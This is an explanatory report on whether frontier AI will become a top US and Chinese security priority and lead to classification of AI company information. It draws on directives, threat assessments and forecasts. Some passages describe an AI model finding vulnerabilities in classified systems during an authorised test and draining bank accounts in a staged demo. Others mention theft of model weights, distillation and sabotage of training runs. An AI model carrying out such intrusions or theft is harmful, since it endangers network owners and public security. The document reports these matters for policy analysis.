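# Whether AI Will Become a Top US and Chinese National-Security Priority by the Late 2020s, and What That Implies for Classifying AI Information

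## What is the forecast, and what do "top priority" and "classified" mean?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, do that work. They know a good deal that they do not publish, including how they train their models, what an unreleased model can do, and where their own security is weak. Governments are increasingly interested in this knowledge because models that write software can also find security flaws in computer networks, and armed forces already use AI to help choose targets. Some forecasters expect this interest to grow until AI is the top security issue for both the US and Chinese governments and much of what the companies know is a state secret.

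That forecast combines two claims. The priority claim is that frontier AI will become the leading national-security issue for both the US and Chinese governments before 2030. The classification claim is that officials will then classify important information about AI companies, formally marking it as secret on security grounds and restricting it to people with security clearances.

A short version of the forecast appeared in 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI and forecasting. During a discussion of whistleblowing at AI companies, one writer predicted that AI would be the number one security issue for the United States by 2026 or 2027, and that a lot of important information would become classified soon after. A commenter who posts as jbash accepted that some officials would want to classify things but doubted that they could do it quickly or broadly. The wider forecast adds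 China and extends the date to the end of the decade. It also requires only that AI be "a top priority", which is a much easier standard to meet than "number one", because an issue can be among a government's five main concerns for ten years without ever coming first.

Either claim could come true without the other. A government that makes AI its top priority may want to use it quickly, and secrecy slows use. In June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it orders those agencies to speed up adoption and to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a turn from careful governance to fast adoption. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports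 that the memorandum also requires agencies to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries, which gives them a reason for secrecy. Conversely, officials classify material every day in fields that no president has ranked first, and US rules don't make high priority a condition of secrecy.

### The agencies

Six bodies matter most to both claims.

- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's classified and military networks.
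- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad, carries out covert action and analyses foreign developments for US leaders.
- The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies as a group, and the director's office (ODNI) publishes their yearly assessment of threats.
- The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, runs the US armed forces, buys their technology and contains the NSA.
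- China's Ministry of State Security combines espionage abroad with counter-intelligence at home.
- The People's Liberation Army is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party and has intelligence and cyber units of its own.

Other departments can matter as much for a time. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, notes in its guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that the Treasury had very little to do with AI policy at the start of 2026. By June, the Treasury was helping to lead the government's testing of frontier models.

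### How to tell whether AI is a top priority

Officials call many things a top priority, so the phrase needs tests that an outsider can check. Five tests are workable, though some provide much stronger evidence than others.

The easiest test to run is AI's place in official threat assessments. The opening list of "top concerns" for the US homeland in the ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) covers organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, major-power competition and weapons of mass destruction. AI comes on page 12, under "Technological Challenges", beside quantum computing. On a plain reading, AI was not the number one issue in March 2026.

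The order of topics in the assessment is an imperfect guide to priority. The director, Tulsi Gabbard (2026), told senators that the assessment followed a "structure of priorities" already laid out, so the order is not purely the analysts' ranking of dangers. The assessment also deals mainly with the coming year, which leaves little room for a danger that analysts expect in 2029. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) observed that ODNI treats AI less as a separate threat than as a force that shapes all the others. AI might therefore never get its own entry at the top of the list, even if it makes every threat on the list worse. A fair test would be whether the assessment names AI among its opening concerns. China publishes no comparable yearly ranking, so the test there has to rest on Party plans and leaders' speeches.

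Presidential directives are another sign of priority, and the United States has plenty on AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) went to fifteen senior officials, from the Secretary of State to the National Cyber Director. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject, NSM-25, so presidents of both parties have thought AI worth a security directive. Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set deadlines of 30 and 60 days for most of its tasks. But directives are easy for a president to issue, and NSPM-11 belongs to a numbered series that covers many subjects. Horizon notes that the executive order gives no role to the National Security Council, traditionally the president's own staff for security policy. That would be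 odd if AI were the country's top security issue, although the National Security Advisor does review several of the products that NSPM-11 calls for.

Spending is better evidence if it is measured as AI's share of the defence and intelligence budgets, because the dollar total can rise along with everything else. That share is hard to measure because AI spending is included in spending on drones, satellite analysis and data centres, and much intelligence spending is secret. One item to follow is the "compute roadmap" under NSPM-11, a plan to give the security agencies enough computing power to run advanced AI. If the government is serious about the plan, later budgets will have to fund it. Outsiders can only estimate China's spending.

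New organisations are evidence that AI is a priority when they have staff and the power to make decisions. The NSA has an AI Security Center, the Treasury is to lead a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds, and the federal personnel office is to set up a reserve of vetted outside experts. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency shares responsibility for testing frontier models, but this new duty is weak evidence of priority because the agency had lost about a third of its staff in the year before June 2026, according to Horizon.

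The hardest test to pass is whether a government will accept commercial losses or diplomatic friction for the sake of the issue. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model, which directly limits what an American company may sell. In the same month, however, the White House specified in Executive Order 14409 that the order's section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

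Some of these tests should count more than others. A government that gave AI a large and rising share of its security budget, and accepted real losses to protect it, should count as treating AI as a top priority even if its threat assessment still listed drug cartels first. Directives and new offices alone would not be enough.

### What information is at stake

"Information about AI companies" covers at least six kinds of thing, and they differ in who holds them and in how easily they escape.

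Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Harrison D's Shortform*, a memo on an effective-altruism forum, argues that there is an economic reason to steal them, because training a large model costs a great deal while running it is comparatively cheap, and a thief avoids the training cost. Weights are also files, which a company can lock up, count and monitor. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues for government help in securing models that are still inside the company, which a rival state might want to sabotage as well as steal.

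Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models that give a developer an advantage. They are harder to guard than model weights because a method may fit in a short document or in the memory of an engineer who changes jobs. A rival can also get part of the benefit without the weights or the method through distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a better one. Under NSPM-11, the NSA's AI Security Center is to help willing companies defend against distillation.

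Capability test results show what a model can do, especially what dangerous things it can do. Both companies and the government run these tests. Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyber operations, in which the NSA's director has the final say. Models that pass a threshold become "covered frontier models". Developers will get the assessments only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how the government rated its own model (Breaking Defense, 2026). Giving this work to the NSA affects how much others learn about it. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to handle evaluation instead.

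There are two kinds of security weakness. The first is flaws in the AI companies' own defences, including their data centres and the factories that supply them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of what a national effort to build superhuman AI would involve, warns that data centres built from today's parts could contain components that China has tampered with, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. The second is flaws that AI models find in everyone else's software. A list of these that haven't yet been fixed is useful to both defenders and attackers.

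Government uses include which systems agencies run their purchased models on, what data the models process, and which decisions they inform. The companies know part of this as suppliers. Horizon reports that the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, have been studying how to run leading commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, Guariglia (2026) objected that secrecy about government uses keeps the public and lawmakers from knowing when generative AI makes mistakes.

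Plans and timelines include when a company expects to finish its next model, how much computing power it will use and what it thinks the model will be able to do. Under the voluntary arrangement in Executive Order 14409, a developer can ask the government to look at a model still under development, and can give it a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Participating officials will know about some models well before the public does.

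### The steps of secrecy

Classification is nearly the most restrictive of several ways to keep such information from spreading. The steps below run roughly from least to most restrictive.

A trade secret is valuable information that a company chooses to keep confidential. The company binds its staff by contract and can sue people who steal the information, but it can also publish it at any time. Most model weights and algorithmic secrets fall into this category.

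Controlled unclassified information is unclassified US government information that holders must still protect and may not freely share. People don't need a security clearance to see it. AI companies usually encounter it through government contracts.

Under an export control, a company needs a licence before it sends a technology abroad or shows it to a foreign national, even inside the United States (a "deemed export"). The control does not make the technology secret among Americans, so a US citizen can keep working with it without a clearance. It can still be very disruptive for a laboratory with many foreign researchers.

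The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) defines three levels of classified information by the harm that a leak could reasonably do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The official who classifies information must be able to identify or describe that damage, and must choose the lower level when in real doubt. To see the information, a person needs a favourable decision on eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. If the official cannot set an earlier end date, information normally stays classified for ten years, extendable to 25, with narrow exceptions such as the identities of human sources. The order also limits whose information officials may classify, and these limits matter a great deal for private companies. The order still governs classification, and the Information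 Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system, issued guidance under it in July 2026 in *Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver* (2026).

A special access programme adds limits on top of classification. Unless the president authorises someone else, only the heads of five departments and the DNI, or their principal deputies, can create one. They may do so when a statute requires it, or when they find that the threat to specific information is exceptional and the ordinary rules for its classification level will not protect it. The number of people with access should be "reasonably small", and the agency must review the programme every year.

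These steps rank information by its legal protection, which can differ from its protection in practice. A company may guard its weights more tightly than some offices guard a Confidential memo. The same fact can also fall under two steps at once. Suppose a developer and the NSA each measure how well a new model breaks into networks. The developer's figure is a trade secret that the developer is free to publish. The NSA's figure may be classified, and the engineers who built the model may have no right to see it.

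The classification claim therefore has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading requires only that the government classify information it produces itself about the companies' models, which Executive Order 14409 already provides for. The strong reading requires officials to classify what the companies make and hold, especially weights and algorithmic secrets. The LessWrong prediction is about lots of important information, so it only makes sense on the strong reading.

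## Why do some expect AI to become the leading security issue soon, and why do others doubt it?

Most people who expect AI to reach the top of the security agenda start from a forecast about the technology. They think AI will soon match human experts at most intellectual work, a level usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and later far surpass them, a level called superintelligence. They expect governments to act once officials see what the systems can do. Each forecast therefore includes a timeline for the technology and an explanation of how its capabilities would lead governments to act. Most of the debate is about the timelines, but the explanations matter more for predicting what governments will do, and forecasters give rather different ones.

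### A government project by 2027 or 2028

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case that AI will soon become the leading security issue in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner expects the project to come about in stages. Models improve so visibly from year to year that leading scientists, executives and officials come to agree that AGI is close. Then a model does something frightening, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or hacking a critical system on its own. Chinese spies are discovered to have penetrated the leading American laboratories, which he thinks is fairly likely to be a major part of the final trigger. The mood in Washington turns sombre around 2026 or 2027,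 and the project follows.

Aschenbrenner's main analogy is Covid. In a few weeks of early 2020, American authorities went from playing the virus down to shutting the country, and Congress then spent more than a tenth of GDP. But by March 2020 people were already falling ill, so officials did not have to trust a forecast, which weakens the comparison. In his other precedent, the atomic bomb, more than two years passed between Einstein's 1939 letter to the president and the start of the full-scale effort in December 1941. Aschenbrenner accepts this and expects the government to be late and clumsy again.

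Aschenbrenner thinks the project could work without state ownership of the companies. It could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture that the laboratories join more or less voluntarily. But he expects a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site, where they would face extreme vetting and constant monitoring and would work in a SCIF, a room built for handling classified material. He thinks this is necessary because no private company could keep its model weights from Chinese intelligence agencies if stealing them became the agencies' top priority. Secrecy is therefore one of the project's main purposes, and anyone who accepts his whole argument would expect AI to become a top security priority and information about it to be classified.

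Aschenbrenner also warned that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That window closed in June 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell whether he was right, since a competent theft of algorithmic secrets may leave no public trace.

### Hacking first, then contracts and clearances

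*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the scenario, the government gets involved because of AI's hacking ability.

- **Mid-2026:** China's leader begins to nationalise Chinese AI research, and the companies start sharing what they know.
- **Late 2026:** The Pentagon expands its contracts with OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research, though its own procurement rules slow it down.
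- **February 2027:** OpenBrain shows officials a model that is slightly worse than the best human hackers but can run in thousands of copies. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. The president considers nationalisation and decides against it, and China steals the model's weights.
- **May 2027:** OpenBrain's Pentagon contract requires everyone who works on its models to have a security clearance within two months.
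- **August 2027:** The White House wiretaps OpenBrain employees. It also draws up plans to hand other companies' data centres to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

In one of the scenario's two endings, the president uses the Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. A commenter quotes this ending in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*.

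Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, explained its focus on hacking in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Models are improving especially fast at writing code, hackers need no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be bioterrorists. He therefore expects cyberattacks to be the first AI threat that frightens governments. This is a more plausible route to government concern than a general awakening to AGI, because intelligence agencies already have staff who attack and defend networks and can judge for themselves how good a model is.

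In the scenario, OpenBrain agrees by contract to a clearance rule because it wants to keep the White House friendly, and the White House can cut red tape for it or slow its competitors. The rule pushes out some foreigners, people with suspect political views and AI safety sympathisers, whom officials see as possible whistleblowers. By then, the company has already kept its best model from the public for months for its own reasons. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes the same commercial incentive for real companies, which have little reason to sell rivals an unreleased model that speeds up their own research. A lack of public information about a new model may therefore be due to trade secrecy rather than classification.

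The dates in AI 2027 are uncertain. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. In July 2025 they pushed back their median forecast for superhuman coding AI by about a year and a half. In the scenario, the US government mostly acts after a new model appears, so technical delays would also delay the political response. An author with a median of 2035 should expect much of the sequence to happen after the 2020s.

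Even with the rapid AI progress it imagines, *AI 2027* ranks AI only second on the president's list of priorities in February 2027. In a footnote, it reserves first place for whatever crisis is happening at the time, perhaps an arms build-up around Taiwan or a new war in the Middle East. This is a sensible view of how presidents spend their time, and another reason not to require that AI rank first to count as a top priority.

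### Fear of a rival's monopoly

Aschenbrenner's argument and *AI 2027* both assume that a particular model will impress American officials. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) assumes only that states are suspicious of each other. The paper argues that if one state tries to build superintelligence first, its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The state could lose control of the system, which would endanger every other state, or it could keep control and might then gain weapons that its rivals cannot counter, such as a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure or sensors that reveal where nuclear submarines are hiding.

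"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run to physical strikes on data centres. The paper notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It gives no date, and argues that the AI superpowers are already in this standoff.

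This reasoning applies to China as easily as to the United States, so it is useful for forecasting both countries' priorities. It also implies immediate work for intelligence agencies, because a state cannot deter a project it has not found. But it is weaker evidence of what governments will do, since *Superintelligence Strategy* is largely a set of recommendations and leaders may not follow its logic.

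A government that followed the advice of Hendrycks and colleagues would hide its model weights but reveal a fair amount about its data centres. They want states to protect the weights mainly from terrorists and small hostile states. They also want transparency into data centres and clearly communicated steps of escalation, because a rival that can't see what is going on may assume the worst and attack.

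### Speeches, money and attention

A LessWrong writer predicted that AI would be the top US security issue by 2026 or 2027, based partly on talks by recent intelligence chiefs. According to the writer, Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director who joined OpenAI's board, listed AI and the protection of model weights among the agency's main concerns. Timothy Haugh, a later NSA director, called cybersecurity and AI top challenges and said more than 7,000 NSA analysts were using language models. William Burns, a former CIA director, called adapting to new technology the first test of the agency's success. Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence, was most concerned about Russia and China using generative AI to interfere in elections.

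The talks show that senior people were paying attention to AI, but they focused on different issues. Only Nakasone's worry about model weights is a direct reason to keep what AI companies know secret. Burns's test and Haugh's headcount are about agencies using more AI, and Haines's concern could become a top priority without anyone classifying a training method.

The writer next cited chip policy as evidence. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, Chinese buyers find ways around the rules, and officials respond by tightening them. This is real and costly state action. But the writer acknowledged that Washington uses export controls on many technologies, so their use on AI is weak evidence of how highly AI ranks among security issues.

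The rest of the case concerned money and public attention. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together had about $10 billion of revenue in 2024, and OpenAI claimed 400 million weekly users. The writer argued that even officials who understand nothing about AI will notice where money and people are going. This is plausible, and it doesn't depend on a frightening demonstration. But money and public attention could just as easily make AI an economic or electoral issue, which other departments would handle.

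### Why others expect less

Early doubts were mostly about the technology. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected, so this criticism is now weaker. Doubts about institutions have held up better.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will take decades to unfold. They distinguish four stages, which are inventing AI methods, building products with them, people adopting those products, and the effects spreading through the economy. Each stage limits how fast change can happen. Electricity and the internet were also "normal" technologies in their sense, and both changed the world gradually. They reject the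 idea of a sudden jump to superintelligence, and they warn that drastic policies designed for one would do harm if AI turned out to be normal.

By November 2026 the argument had shifted a little. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. By the same reasoning, a better model does not alter the military balance until an army has tested it, bought it, connected it to its own data and changed how its units work.

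Slow adoption is a weaker objection to the priority claim than it first seems. It delays AI's effects, but officials can become frightened long before those effects arrive. They can rank a danger first because of one demonstration, or because they believe a rival is about to get ahead, and the standoff Hendrycks and colleagues describe depends entirely on such beliefs. The institutional argument weakens the classification claim more. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and a government gains little by classifying one company's model if foreigners can download something nearly as good.

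Other problems also compete to be the top security priority. The US intelligence agencies' March 2026 assessment opened with drug trafficking, terrorism and other threats to the homeland, and a war can suddenly take over a president's attention. AI could also easily become the issue voters care about most without dominating intelligence briefings. In *AI 2027*, most of the public dislikes the leading company, so the White House has to calm voters with job training and unemployment insurance while it races China.

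American opinion is also split over how much control the state should have. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every technological revolution brings demands for central management, and that AI is the latest case. From the left, Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that a weapon of mass destruction should not be in the hands of oligarchs. Neither position obviously favours classification, since Thierer wants less government control and public ownership could come with more disclosure.

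Governments also have commercial reasons to avoid secrecy, because they want to use AI and sell it, and secrecy hinders both. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the president's advisers warn that nationalising OpenBrain would destroy a source of wealth. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how restrictions on American models push other countries to build their own or adopt Chinese ones. Alibaba's Qwen is already the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. American restrictions may therefore help China, the country they are meant to hold back. RUSI also reports that President Trump favours the government taking equity stakes in AI companies, which would give the Treasury a share of the gains from their sales.

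### Control without ownership

Some forecast an outcome between a Manhattan Project and business as usual, sometimes called "soft nationalisation". The state would get most of what it wants from AI companies through contracts, access rules and pressure, without taking over their ownership or daily management.

Several writers who expect fast AI progress also expect governments to treat AI companies as strategic. Aschenbrenner compares them to Boeing, and Astral Codex Ten compares them to uranium miners, which are private businesses that governments watch closely because of what they produce. Governments may fear the companies themselves as well as China. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects every country's military to end up wholly dependent on AI for protection against other AI-run militaries, which could give the leading AI company unprecedented power. Aschenbrenner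 makes a similar point, that AI chief executives would in effect hold the nuclear button.

RUSI gives the fullest account of how such control works in practice. It covers the government's early access to new models, an export directive, the Pentagon's designation of one company as a supply-chain risk, and the appeal of government contracts, all in 2026. Companies grant early access voluntarily, but one that has seen the government punish a competitor may not feel free to refuse. Because no shared standard sets who may see a model and when, each company negotiates with Washington alone and from a weak position.

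AI Frontiers suggests a lighter version, in which the government would share intelligence about hackers with companies, require them to tell it more about their unreleased models, and perhaps require security clearances for key staff.

If the middle view is right, AI could become a top security priority without the strong version of the classification claim coming true. The state would classify its own tests and plans, while the companies' weights and methods would remain heavily guarded trade secrets. But in *AI 2027*, contracts are also how OpenBrain becomes subject to secrecy, so soft control could gradually turn into classification as contract terms are added.

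### Putting numbers on it

These forecasters give dates more readily than probabilities. *AI 2027* gives medians ranging from 2028 to 2035 for the arrival of AGI, but none for government actions. Aschenbrenner calls the government project inevitable. The LessWrong writer gave superintelligence by 2027 a low probability and predicted widespread classification without saying how likely it was.

Any odds on state action would depend heavily on how the question is worded. "Will the United States nationalise an AI company by 2030?" would resolve "no" even if Aschenbrenner's joint venture had gone ahead exactly as he described. "Will any official classify information about a frontier model?" is so broad that the answer is already yes. A better question would specify what the government has to classify and who made it, such as "By the end of 2030, will the US government have classified the weights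 of a model that a private company trained with its own money?"

AI has advanced faster over the past ten years than the public or most specialists expected, as Kokotajlo and colleagues note in the scenario's footnotes. People who expect slow government action could still be right, because most state action needs a legislative vote or a procurement decision, while a company can train a better model without either. Faster progress would give officials something to react to sooner, but how long they would take and which tool they would choose would remain uncertain. Very fast progress might even make classification less likely. The LessWrong writer partly conceded this, saying that superintelligence by 2027 could arrive before agencies can adapt, whereas a date of 2030 would leave them enough time.

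Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 that AI becomes a top security priority in the United States by 2030, and a probability of 0.2 that, if it does, officials classify a broad range of what AI companies make and know. The second estimate lowers the probability that both happen to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, or about one in six.

| Forecaster | AI becomes a top priority | Broad classification, if it does | Both |
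|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

A and B give the same probability that AI will become a top priority, but B thinks broad secrecy is more likely than not, while A thinks it is unlikely. C is much more confident than A that AI will become a top priority, yet their estimates of broad classification, the outcome that would matter to a journalist or whistleblower, differ by only three points. A's estimate should also include the chance of broad classification if AI does not become a top priority. If that chance is 0.05, it adds 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, for a total of 0.17. Evidence about how governments choose between secrecy and their other tools would therefore improve this forecast far more than another impressive benchmark result.

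### Where the sides really differ

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that AI matters to national security and that governments will become more involved. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) even endorses a shared list of policies, including developer transparency, independent auditing and greater government capacity to track AI. The first two would give more information to the public or independent parties.

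The deepest disagreement is over how much a short lead matters. Aschenbrenner thinks that a few months could decide a war. If so, one stolen file could be a national disaster, and almost any sacrifice for secrecy is justified. Narayanan and Kapoor think the advantage goes to whoever puts AI to use across a whole society. On that view, a government that restricts access to its best models mostly slows its own progress.

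People also disagree about what it takes to make officials act. Aschenbrenner expects a growing consensus and a few frightening demonstrations to be enough. People who think governments act only after serious damage at home will expect AI to become a top priority later, or say the timing depends on an accident that no one can predict. The history of earlier technologies is more relevant to this question than any forecast about AI models.

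People also disagree about whether secrecy would work, and the two sides don't correspond neatly to optimists and pessimists about AI. In *AI 2027*, many algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation, and a spy keeps passing them on after security clearances are introduced. Some readers take this as an argument for much harsher controls, while others think it suggests that officials should protect the model weights and stop trying to keep the ideas secret.

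Finally, it is unclear how much classification would add if the government can already get what it wants from AI companies. Officials who can see a model early, stop its sale abroad and set security rules by contract have most of what they need. Classification would require security clearances for thousands of engineers, which would take a long time and cause the companies to lose many of their foreign staff. However, officials would still need a way to stop Americans from telling other Americans what they know, and a government that came to care about that would have a reason to classify.

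## How high does AI rank for US military and intelligence agencies now?

In March 2026, the Director of National Intelligence discussed cartels, terrorism, missiles, hackers and the Arctic with senators before turning to AI. Officials later learned that an AI model could find weaknesses in the government's classified systems within hours. By the end of June, the director of the CIA was comparing the most capable models to nuclear weapons. Agencies' budgets and organisation have changed less than the way officials talk about AI, and most of the budget and organisational changes are meant to help agencies use it.

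### Threat assessments and strategies

The yearly threat assessment has never opened with AI, though AI has become more prominent in it. The 2023 and 2024 editions began with China, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea. The 2025 edition, the first of Trump's second term, opened with cartels, gangs and terrorists instead and discussed AI mostly in its pages on China. The 2026 edition again put threats to the homeland first but gave AI its own heading.

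Under that heading, ODNI gives AI about one page in a document of more than thirty, and most of that page is about competition. ODNI calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century", names China as the most capable competitor and reports that China aims to replace the United States as the world's AI leader by 2030. It notes that armed forces have already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting, and it insists that humans must keep control of the machines. It doesn't mention anyone stealing model weights or training methods from American companies. The section on cyber threats, which covers four hostile states and ransomware gangs, doesn't mention AI.

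Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, told the Senate intelligence committee that AI would probably accelerate cyber threats. She cited an August 2025 case in which hackers used an AI tool to extort money from government, health care, emergency and religious institutions.

Some headlines went much further than ODNI's report. The Defense Post's was *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report*, but AI is not among the six "top concerns" that ODNI lists for the homeland. Defense One used "top global threat" in its headline but "major subtheme" in the article, and the article's wording is accurate. The report's chapter on technology comes directly after the homeland, ahead of military threats, space, cyber and weapons of mass destruction. This order is not a ranking, because ODNI explains in its foreword that it arranges everything after the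 homeland by type of threat and by region.

AI ranks higher in the National Security Strategy, which the White House published in late 2025 and which Gabbard named as the source of the assessment's priorities. Four of the strategy's five core interests abroad concern regions: the Western Hemisphere, the Indo-Pacific, Europe and the Middle East. The fifth is that American technology and standards should lead the world, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. That would satisfy a loose reading of "a top priority", although AI shares the place with two other technologies and the goal is as much commercial as military. The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2026 is weaker evidence that AI is a top priority, because AI isn't one of its four lines of effort, though it can serve all of them. Those are defending the homeland, deterring China, getting allies to pay more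 for their own defence and rebuilding the arms industry.

### A model that found flaws in classified systems

ODNI stopped taking in new information for its assessment on 14 March, so the assessment does not cover the event that most changed attitudes in Washington. In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a model called Mythos only to a vetted set of organisations, under a scheme named Project Glasswing. Mythos is unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. According to The Next Web (2026), it had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, across all the major operating systems and browsers. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for being careful about security.

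US intelligence agencies then tried the model on their own systems. This became public on 11 June, when Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate intelligence committee, told a Senate banking committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He cited General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* describes how social media users took Warner's remark out of context. Warner had been arguing that the government should require tests of the most advanced models before their release, and *The Economist* quoted him accurately. About a week later, posts claimed that an AI had hacked the NSA. According to Tom's Hardware, the journalist who wrote the *Economist* report then explained that the break-in was part of an authorised internal test in which the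 agencies used Mythos together with other tools.

A US official, speaking anonymously, gave a more cautious account of the same test. The official confirmed that Mythos found vulnerabilities in highly secure systems within hours, but said this did not mean the model could have exploited them in that time (Finley 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

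The two accounts differ greatly, because a flaw becomes a break-in only if an attacker can reach it and no later defense stops the attack, and classified networks are mostly cut off from the internet. Warner's version is also second-hand and comes from a senator with an agenda to promote, so the official's version is probably safer to rely on. For judging priority, though, which version is right matters less than the fact that the head of the NSA took the result to the vice-chair of the committee that oversees him. Officials have less reason to exaggerate the weakness of their own networks to the people who supervise them than to a conference audience.

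The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026) describes a closed demonstration of Mythos for Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee. On Anthropic's instructions, the model found a weak point in a bank's software, used it to take money out of accounts and then repaired it. "They showed us what it could do, and it's scary," Garbarino said afterwards. Anthropic chose what to show, so the demonstration is better evidence of what frightens legislators than of what the model could do to a real bank.

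The sharpest doubts came from more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, some from Adobe and Nvidia, who wrote to the administration after it ordered Anthropic to keep its newest models from foreign nationals. They wanted the order lifted. The Associated Press reported that they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many of them said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for the same work. They had an interest in the outcome, since some of them used these models to defend networks. If several models can do what Mythos did, and some of those are free to download, the danger to government networks extends beyond one company's product. That would be a reason to rank AI higher as a security problem, but also to expect less from keeping any single model secret.

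One of the main disagreements among forecasters is whether officials will act after a demonstration or only after serious damage. Mythos is relevant evidence. Scott Alexander had predicted that hacking would be the first AI ability to frighten governments, and Mythos's hacking ability alarmed officials enough to act even though there was no known victim. But their response within the same month was a voluntary testing scheme and one export restriction, far less than Aschenbrenner expects.

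### What NSPM-11 asked for and what followed

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, during these events, but much of it has little to do with Mythos. In the memorandum, the White House groups its policy under four "pillars".

- **Adoption:** agencies are to get the most advanced frontier models to their staff "without delay".
- **Adaptation:** they should buy commercial or open-source AI and adjust it, and build their own only where security or the mission rules that out.
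- **Assurance:** AI systems must be reliable and controllable, and no company or adversary may be able to switch off or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval.
- **Accountability:** commanders and agency heads answer for lawful use, and agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

Eleven of the memorandum's tasks came with a deadline, either 90 or 120 days after the signing.

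| Due in 2026 | Task | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons | Rules for use |
| 3 September | Issue a policy for governing AI in national-security systems | Rules for use |
| 3 September | Issue a classified annex on sensitive matters | Secret |
| 3 September | Plan computing facilities, some of them high-security, and an AI test range | Use |
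| 3 October | Speed up purchases of the newest models from several suppliers | Use |
| 3 October | Form partnerships with willing companies to help secure their AI | Protecting companies |
| 3 October | Start exchanging data and models between agencies | Use |
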